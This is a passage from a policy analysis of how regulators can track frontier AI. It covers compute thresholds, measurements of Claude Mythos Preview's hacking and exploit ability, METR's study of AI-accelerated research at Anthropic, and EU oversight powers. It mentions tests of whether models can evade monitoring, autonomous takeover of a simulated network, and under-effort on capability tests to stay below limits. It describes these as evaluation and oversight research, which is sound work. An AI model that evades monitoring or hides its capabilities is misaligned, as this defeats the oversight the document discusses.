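Kaplan would prefer to combine several measures, including capability scores taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and external auditors working inside the company. These capability scores would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, and would also reflect gains from better algorithms at any stage of training.

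A capability score gives less warning than training compute because the model must first be trained and tested. Its accuracy also depends on how well testers draw out the model's abilities, and a developer that wanted to stay under a limit would have a reason not to try very hard. A regulator could reduce the delay by asking for scores from snapshots taken during training, and could use compute to decide which developers have to supply them.

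Anthropic's framework for regulation, published in June 2026, combines compute with company size. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would cover developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic proposes reviewing these criteria at least once a year and eventually switching to capability thresholds, because it expects dangerous models to need less and less compute.

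Revenue and spending are easier to audit than a secret training run. Criteria based on them would exempt a startup that trains one fairly large model, but also a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes easier as efficiency improves.

Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft federal bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who objected in October that the bill's $10^{25}$ compute threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This is plausible if the compute threshold applies alone, but if the bill keeps the framework's financial criteria, it would cover a startup only once the company earned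 or spent on a very large scale.

### Counting compute outside the training run

A model can also become more capable without further training if it does more computation before it answers. Transformer's 2024 article suggested that regulators could count this run-time compute too. Producing a token takes about $2N$ operations, so the model in the earlier example would need about $8\times10^{14}$ for a 1,000-token answer. If it first wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it would need about 100 times as much and might solve a problem it would otherwise fail, but its training compute would still be $4.8\times10^{25}$ operations.

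Run-time compute is hard to use as a threshold because it varies between requests, and much of it depends on users' choices after release. A more practical rule would require the developer to run its safety tests with the largest amount of reasoning it plans to offer. Even then, a customer could exceed the tested amount by running many copies of the model on the same problem.

Another proposal is for developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. A panel of experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended this in November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The amount would not show whether a particular model is dangerous, and it could grow without producing useful results. But McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research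 on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger. If McCandlish is right, a sharp rise in this compute would be a sign that efficiency may soon improve faster than sixfold a year, and that regulators will need to revise their training thresholds sooner.

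## Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in hacking ability

Regulators need tests that show what a model can do, and in spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for many of them. Anthropic, the British government and several independent groups all found a jump in its hacking ability but could not say precisely how large it was.

### From internal tests to a limited release

Anthropic began using the model internally in February 2026, then set it to search real software for security flaws. By April it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time, had found about 500 unknown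 flaws in open-source software.

To attack software, a hacker must find a flaw and then build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the software do something it should not allow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, though in a test version of the browser without some of its usual protections.

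Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not release it to the public. It gave access to 11 large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. According to the system card, the decision not to release the model publicly did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for such capabilities, told Axios that other companies would have similar models in six to 18 months.

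On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting in Washington. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Some of those involved took Powell's presence as a sign that the officials saw a risk to the whole financial system. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's main lenders three days later.

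Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". But Graham said that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, and that it chose the limited release after feedback from early testers. It is therefore unclear whether the government affected the release.

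### The British tests

AISI tested the model before its release and published the results in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

Each puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real attack combines many. AISI therefore also uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

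The average number of steps completed is a partial-credit score, and it gave some warning. Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack, though it never completed it. Someone who tracked only completed attacks would have seen no progress until Mythos Preview.

The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones. It had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

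In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts it also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the April version had never done. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

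Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much on the first network nearly one time in five. The success on the second network makes a real improvement more likely. AISI points out that later versions of a model can differ in ability without any new release, so a regulator that tests a model once may soon be relying on an outdated result.

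OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts in the same round of tests. This matched Mythos Preview's April score after about a month, much sooner than Graham's estimate of six to 18 months. However, Mythos Preview remained ahead on other tests.

### A capability index and a bend in the trend

No single benchmark can track models over several years, because early models fail nearly all of a hard one and later models pass nearly all of an easy one. A capability index avoids this by combining many. Anthropic adapted the index published by the research organisation Epoch AI, which uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that the score $s$ of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

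$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values of all three that best fit the known scores. Capability and difficulty share one scale, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Models don't all have to take the same tests, so old and new models can appear on the same graph.

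The formula also shows why easy benchmarks are of little help. The invented example below uses $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Benchmark difficulty | Score of a model with capability 150 | Score of a model with capability 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| 155 | 7.6% | 92.4% |

On a 35-question version of the easier benchmark, the weaker model would get a perfect score about 79% of the time and the stronger one almost always. One perfect score would therefore hardly help to tell them apart, whereas results on the harder benchmark show the difference immediately.

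Anthropic's version of the index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, so its score had a wide margin of error. Anthropic estimated that margin by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks.

It then looked for a break in the trend. It plotted the scores of its record-setting models over time, chose one model as the breakpoint, and fitted one straight line before it and another after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 means progress continued at the same pace. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

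The second figure is especially sensitive to error because the later line covers only two models, released about two months apart. An error of one point in Mythos Preview's score would change that slope by about six points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. The reported range also matters for policy because it includes a ratio of 2, and one of Anthropic's danger thresholds is a doubling in the pace of AI progress caused by AI doing the research. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research and therefore judged that the model had not crossed this threshold. It shared further details of that research only with outside reviewers.

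A regulator would also want to know how often the method finds a break that isn't there. Anthropic ran a suitable check, recalculating the index as it would have stood at each earlier release to see whether every new model looked like a break at the time. But Anthropic doesn't report in the system card how many did, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which returned to the earlier trend. It scored about 1 point above the trend line through the models up to Opus 4.6, within the usual margin of error. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the same line, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year.

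This suggests that Mythos Preview may have been a one-off step. But the two releases were so close together that Opus 4.7 had little time to benefit from whatever had produced the jump. Opus 4.7 also has no effect on the slope ratio, which leaves out any model that scores below the record. A regulator using the ratio would have to plot such models separately, or it could miss a return to the old pace.

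Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview in June. Anthropic describes the new model as only modestly better at cyber tasks, which is also consistent with the earlier jump in hacking ability being a single large step.

### Time horizons beyond the longest tasks

METR measures progress in a unit that is easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits another S-shaped curve, which METR (2026) sets out as follows:

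$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a human needs, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is 50%. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and $\beta = 0.6$, the chance is about 82% on a one-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour one.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Agents usually finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and notes that its tasks are tidier than most real work. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do half of everything an employee does in that time.

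METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double about every four months, that range spans nearly a year of progress. Its lower end is below METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, so this result alone could not establish that the newer model was better.

The interval was so wide because METR had too few long tasks. None of its about 230 tasks took a person more than 30 hours. When METR published the result on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

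METR had already anticipated the problem in March, when it tried different ways of analysing the results for Opus 4.6. One calculation replaced the model's occasional failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This should have improved its rating, but the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower and pushed the 50% point further out. Another calculation left out the tasks METR had made public, about 15% of the total, and the horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. With few long tasks to constrain the end of the curve, small choices elsewhere in the analysis can change the horizon a lot.

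The human times are also rough. METR's researchers estimate some of them instead of timing people, and only about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true time.

The two instruments gave consistent results. On 7 April, before METR had published anything about the model, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours from the relationship between index scores and time horizons in earlier models. METR's figure is "at least" 16 hours, so it would also have fitted a prediction of 30 hours.

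### How saturated tests hid the size of the jump

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get so close to the highest achievable score that it can no longer distinguish them. This can happen well below 100%, since some benchmarks contain faulty questions that even a perfect model would fail. Hacking benchmarks were saturating before Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had already solved all the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, so Cybench could not measure how much better the new model was.

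AISI had the same trouble with its own measure of time horizons, which uses short hacking tasks and an 80% success rate. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could calculate a horizon only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allowed on the simulated networks. The limit understates models' abilities but keeps results comparable over time. Even so, the upper end of the estimate was very uncertain. AISI could tell that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had beaten the earlier trend, but it could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

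Saturation also removed some of Anthropic's evidence that the model was safe. For earlier releases, the company had used automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability in AI research, because a model that failed them could hardly replace its scientists. Mythos Preview beat the best human results on all of them. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not replace its researchers, but it based this mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model, which an outside regulator can check less easily than a test score. Anthropic also had less confidence in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

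No public benchmark for exploits was hard enough in April, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, but better tests became available within weeks. On ExploitBench, a new set of 41 real flaws, Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of control over the target in 21 cases. No other model did so in any case under the same conditions. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. These results appeared on 22 May, 45 days after the announcement and almost three months after Anthropic's staff started using the model.

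To measure precisely on the first day, a regulator would need tests that the current best models mostly fail. It might pay for such a test and see only scores of zero for a year, unless the test gave credit for partial success, as ExploitBench does with 16 intermediate steps.

### Whether the ability was emergent

Whether Mythos Preview's hacking ability was emergent, and not just a continuation of earlier progress, depends on which skill one considers.

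In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, into an index like the general one. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The review also explained that some people had called the two models equal because they were looking at tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

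The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The developers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploitation, but that earlier models had already been very good at finding flaws. Exploitation is therefore the better candidate for emergence, although the skill already existed in rare cases, since Opus 4.6 had produced two Firefox exploits.

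People also disagree about where the skill came from. If it was a by-product of general training, as Anthropic says, a regulator could not have found the danger by reading a list of training tasks and would have had to test the model.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects that Anthropic did train the model directly on security tasks, using reinforcement learning. Hacking suits this method because a computer can easily check whether an attack worked, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Anthropic already had hacking tests that it could have turned into training exercises. Millidge's main evidence is that the gains were huge in hacking, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas. In Millidge's experience, a spike in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill.

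Millidge has no inside information and calls the idea highly speculative. Uneven gains are weak evidence for it, because better programming skills would also improve hacking more than other abilities. Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of how it trained the model. A regulator with access to the list of reinforcement-learning tasks could easily settle the dispute. If Millidge is right, a regulator could have seen the risk in that list before training finished. Other developers would also be able to copy the result with existing models, which Millidge expected to happen within a year.

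Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes a similar view from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress. Marcus wrote that the model was tuned to particular things and was not even better at biology than its predecessor. Anthropic's tests contradict his claim about biology. Biologists who used the model to write a difficult laboratory protocol made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6.

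Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, was not surprised by the model. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he calls it about on trend for its size and the computing power used to train it, and notes that people had forecast expert-level hacking for years. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding, because if Anthropic trained a much larger model than before, it could be months ahead of the trend over time and still perform as expected for its size. In that case, the planned training compute would have been the earliest warning. But Ball gives no figures, and Anthropic has not published the model's size or training compute, so nobody outside the company can check.

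A general forecast that models would get better at hacking was also not enough to act on, because a bank couldn't tell from it whether to hurry its software updates in 2026 or in 2028.

### Which authorities knew, and when

Anthropic chose most of the people who learned about the model early. According to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, the company said it briefed senior US officials on the model's full capabilities before any external release. About a week before the announcement, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance discussed AI security by phone with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies.

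In the table, CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American power plants, banks and other essential services. The NSA is the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | What it received | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 7 April | AISI | The model, for testing | Anthropic gave access voluntarily |
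| By 7 April | CISA and the US Commerce Department | Briefings | Anthropic offered them |
| By 19 April | NSA | Use of the model | Terms not public |
| 7 and 8 May | Technology chiefs of US agencies | Briefings on defence | Anthropic hosted them |
| Mid-May | A committee of the House of Representatives | A briefing | Anthropic executives gave it |
| By June | CISA | Full access | After talks between the White House and Anthropic |

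Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) is the source for the May briefings. The NSA's use of the model was odd because the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the NSA reports that British intelligence officials had access to the model through AISI.

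CISA had to wait longer. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the agency had no access, although more than 40 companies and other organisations did. If a power company had asked CISA for advice at that point, the agency could have drawn on descriptions of the model but could not have tried it. CISA had lost over a third of its staff under the Trump administration, and Axios could not establish whether this had slowed it down. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that CISA had had full access for about a week, but that the White House had still not set clear terms for using the model.

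## METR's inside study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving

CISA's late access to Mythos Preview would matter more if each new model came sooner or was further ahead of the last. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked inside Anthropic to find out whether this was happening. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI had become the main reason.

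### Why faster AI research shortens every warning

Developers use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next models. If this speeds up research, dangerous abilities of every kind arrive sooner. In a hypothetical example, a dangerous ability appears once models score 30 points above today's best model on a capability index. If scores rise by 15 points a year, a regulator has two years to prepare. At 1.9 times that pace, it has less than 13 months. A rule that takes 18 months to write would be ready six months early at the slower pace, but about five months late at the faster one.

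Tests of a single model are unlikely to reveal this risk, because it comes from the model's use across a whole company. A model that is an excellent research assistant may refuse to hack and know little about weapons, and so pass every test for those dangers.

How far the speed-up could go depends on a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces better models. Suppose a new generation doubles the speed of research. If the next generation needs three times as much research because the easy improvements are gone, it will take 50% longer to develop than the last one. If it needs only 1.5 times as much, it will take 25% less time. In a July note on the economics of this loop, two researchers at METR (2026) listed shortages that could end an acceleration, such as shortages of data or of computing power for experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of these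 shortages overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

*When AI Builds AI* reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The report calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts at the workshop disagreed about how likely this was.

### What Anthropic let METR see

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

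METR's team received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and records of how much code people and AI agents produced. It also held about 15 interviews. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the study at length, adds that the two Anthropic researchers who probably knew most about measuring the acceleration met with the team often. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

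METR asked whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. It also looked for bottlenecks that might soon slow progress.

### Two years of progress in one

METR answered the first question mainly with Anthropic's version of the capability index. It calculated a slope ratio, as Anthropic had for Mythos Preview, but compared the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate before then. The ratio was 1.9, meaning that progress had been nearly twice as fast since October. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only one way of doing the analysis, and Bot Mutiny reports that other choices changed the estimate.

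| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The last row also draws on evidence that METR could not publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff who worked on the project now hold this view, though some disagree. They had thought a marked acceleration was unlikely because research tends to get harder over time and depends on growth in compute. Thezvi notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

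METR had Anthropic's own compute figures and was confident that larger training runs, which would have been the simplest explanation, had not made the trend steeper. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so it would have had to start growing faster to have that effect. Outsiders had only unreliable estimates of compute and could not have ruled this out.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but considers this figure very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in the speed-up of late 2025.

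### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published its own measures of automation. In September 2026 it reported that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development work. In an earlier essay, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code, not its quality.

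The share of work that Claude leads has a similar weakness, since a quarter of the work may not produce a quarter of the progress. Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by working entirely alone. If Claude leads the more routine projects, the 26% figure overstates its contribution to progress. The figure could also understate that contribution, because Claude helps with projects that people lead.

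Staff reported even larger gains in their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls and interviews in which users of the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

A twelvefold gain for individuals can coexist with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose half of a project's time goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and half on waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up. The project would take 54% of its former time, making it about 1.8 times as fast.

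METR found the staff estimates hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing. Its earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. The new polls are therefore better evidence that staff find the models useful than that research has doubled in speed.

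### Easy grading and a slow start

The index mostly covers well-specified tasks, which a computer program or another model can grade. Anthropic's models could have improved twice as fast at these tasks while improving less at messier ones, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. This gives regulators little reason to worry less about hacking, because hacking is easy to grade.

The ratio could also be too high because the earlier rate was too low. If Anthropic's scores rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 28.5 afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 20 points, the ratio is 1.4, which is also the estimate for all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has two possible explanations for the gap between Anthropic's ratio and the estimate for all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less closely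 tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR sees some reasons to think that Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow. If so, part of the apparent acceleration was the company catching up, and regulators shouldn't expect that part to continue.

METR could also have underestimated how fast the models are improving. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended, and an average over the year gives little weight to a recent change. The index has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

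### What the public models did not show

After Mythos Preview, outsiders could plausibly conclude from the public scores either that progress had sped up or that it had jumped once and then returned to its old pace, as the result for Opus 4.7 suggested. Thezvi was sceptical of the second explanation, but thought that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably defend it.

METR could also see models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. These models continued the steeper trend, which made it much harder to defend the explanation that progress had jumped only once.

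Including the unreleased models changed the estimated acceleration little. According to thezvi, an earlier system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models had put it at about 1.7 times, and the additional internal models raised this to about 1.9. The difference is well within the margin of error. The unreleased models were therefore mainly useful for showing that the faster pace had lasted. Public models would eventually show the same thing, but Model 2 had been finished for more than three months when METR published its study.

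The forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that companies can also run their models with far more computing power than most customers can afford. Even a regulator with access to the public version of every model might therefore underestimate what those models were doing for their developers.

Public business figures are a poor substitute for a study like METR's. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate would rise as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company's own rate did. An agency that used combined revenue as its warning signal could have raised a false alarm.

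### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and say whether its findings depended on it. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

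Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a fuller defence in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give competitors a "roadmap" and increase the risk METR was worried about.

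This is a serious argument, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular one. METR warns that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

Outsiders can still check some of the claims by recalculating the trend from released models and comparing future releases with it. At the invented rates used earlier, the best model of October 2027 should be about 28 points ahead of the best model of October 2026 if the faster pace continues, but only about 15 points ahead if progress has returned to the old pace. METR also saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, so a marked slowdown in that time would be evidence against that assessment. However, these checks take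 up to a year, and none would show how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

The August 2026 risk report shows how an outside reader with access to the private version can add to what the public learns. Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it "plausible" that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of numbers in the private report. The public statement was consistent with this figure but gave readers little indication that it was so close to two.

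### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

The difference mattered because a factor of two is a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a developer can reach this threshold in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, which none of its models seems close to doing. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

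Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold can depend on which pace counts as "normal". The policy compares the current pace with the one Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The current pace is 1.9 times the old one, which is almost exactly at the threshold. But METR's central guesses imply that the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, and the current pace is only about 1.6 times that (1.9 / 1.2), which is below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, nevertheless thought that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the study and the policy.

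Over the following days, Anthropic's answer changed.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | The acceleration is less than twofold |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus for investors | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Anthropic may plausibly have crossed it by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, though the assessment is uncertain |
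| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Anthropic has met it |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations also leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

The last two documents in the table are compatible, because Anthropic based its decision on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its policy allows this for good reason, since by the time benchmark scores establish a faster trend, the research behind those models is already over. In the 2 November prospectus, Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

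But a decision based on forecasts is harder to check, and Anthropic had kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's public study. The prospectus doesn't give the expected acceleration or a date. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so an official who followed only those two pages would have missed the news.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training models. Its policy instead describes plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and test its safeguards more rigorously. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

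### If a regulator did the looking

METR can study a company from the inside only if the company invites it. It receives free access from several of the companies it evaluates, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to work with it again. METR has criticized two Anthropic risk reports, which suggests that this dependence has not silenced it, but a company with something to hide might never have invited it. A regulator with a legal right of entry could choose which company to inspect and when. It could also inspect several companies, which would help explain why the acceleration is 1.9 times for Anthropic's models and 1.4 times for all developers' models together.

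The argument for redaction would also be weaker. Anthropic is concerned that competitors could learn from the details, but an inspector can read them without publishing them. Bank supervisors already see confidential records that they are not allowed to release. The public would still have to trust someone's summary, but the people who could act on the evidence would have read all of it. Thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic's information. That would provide this access once, but a regulator would need it continuously.

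Legal powers could also make the evidence worse. Anthropic's researchers gave METR a great deal of time and explained data that it might otherwise have misread. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. If an unfavourable finding could delay the next model, staff might answer only the exact question and have lawyers review each reply. An inspector would then have to know which data to ask for, and could usefully start with METR's list of what it received.

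One way to get continuous access is through embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working in the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that legislation require them. Anthropic has already begun working with some voluntarily, separately from METR's study. They could reduce the delay considerably, since METR's verdict on the situation of 15 July came out almost four months later. But while the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it, and a regulator will learn only what the terms allow the evaluators to pass on.

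The staffing needs look manageable. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Repeating it twice a year at five companies would take about five full-time specialists. The harder part would be finding five people who can interpret the data and do not already work for one of the companies.

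## How the European Union monitors the most capable models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the legal power to demand information from the developers of the most capable models and to test the models itself. It doesn't need a developer's consent, whereas METR could study Anthropic only because the company agreed.

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with systemic risk, which usually means models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. According to CSET's summary of Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them.

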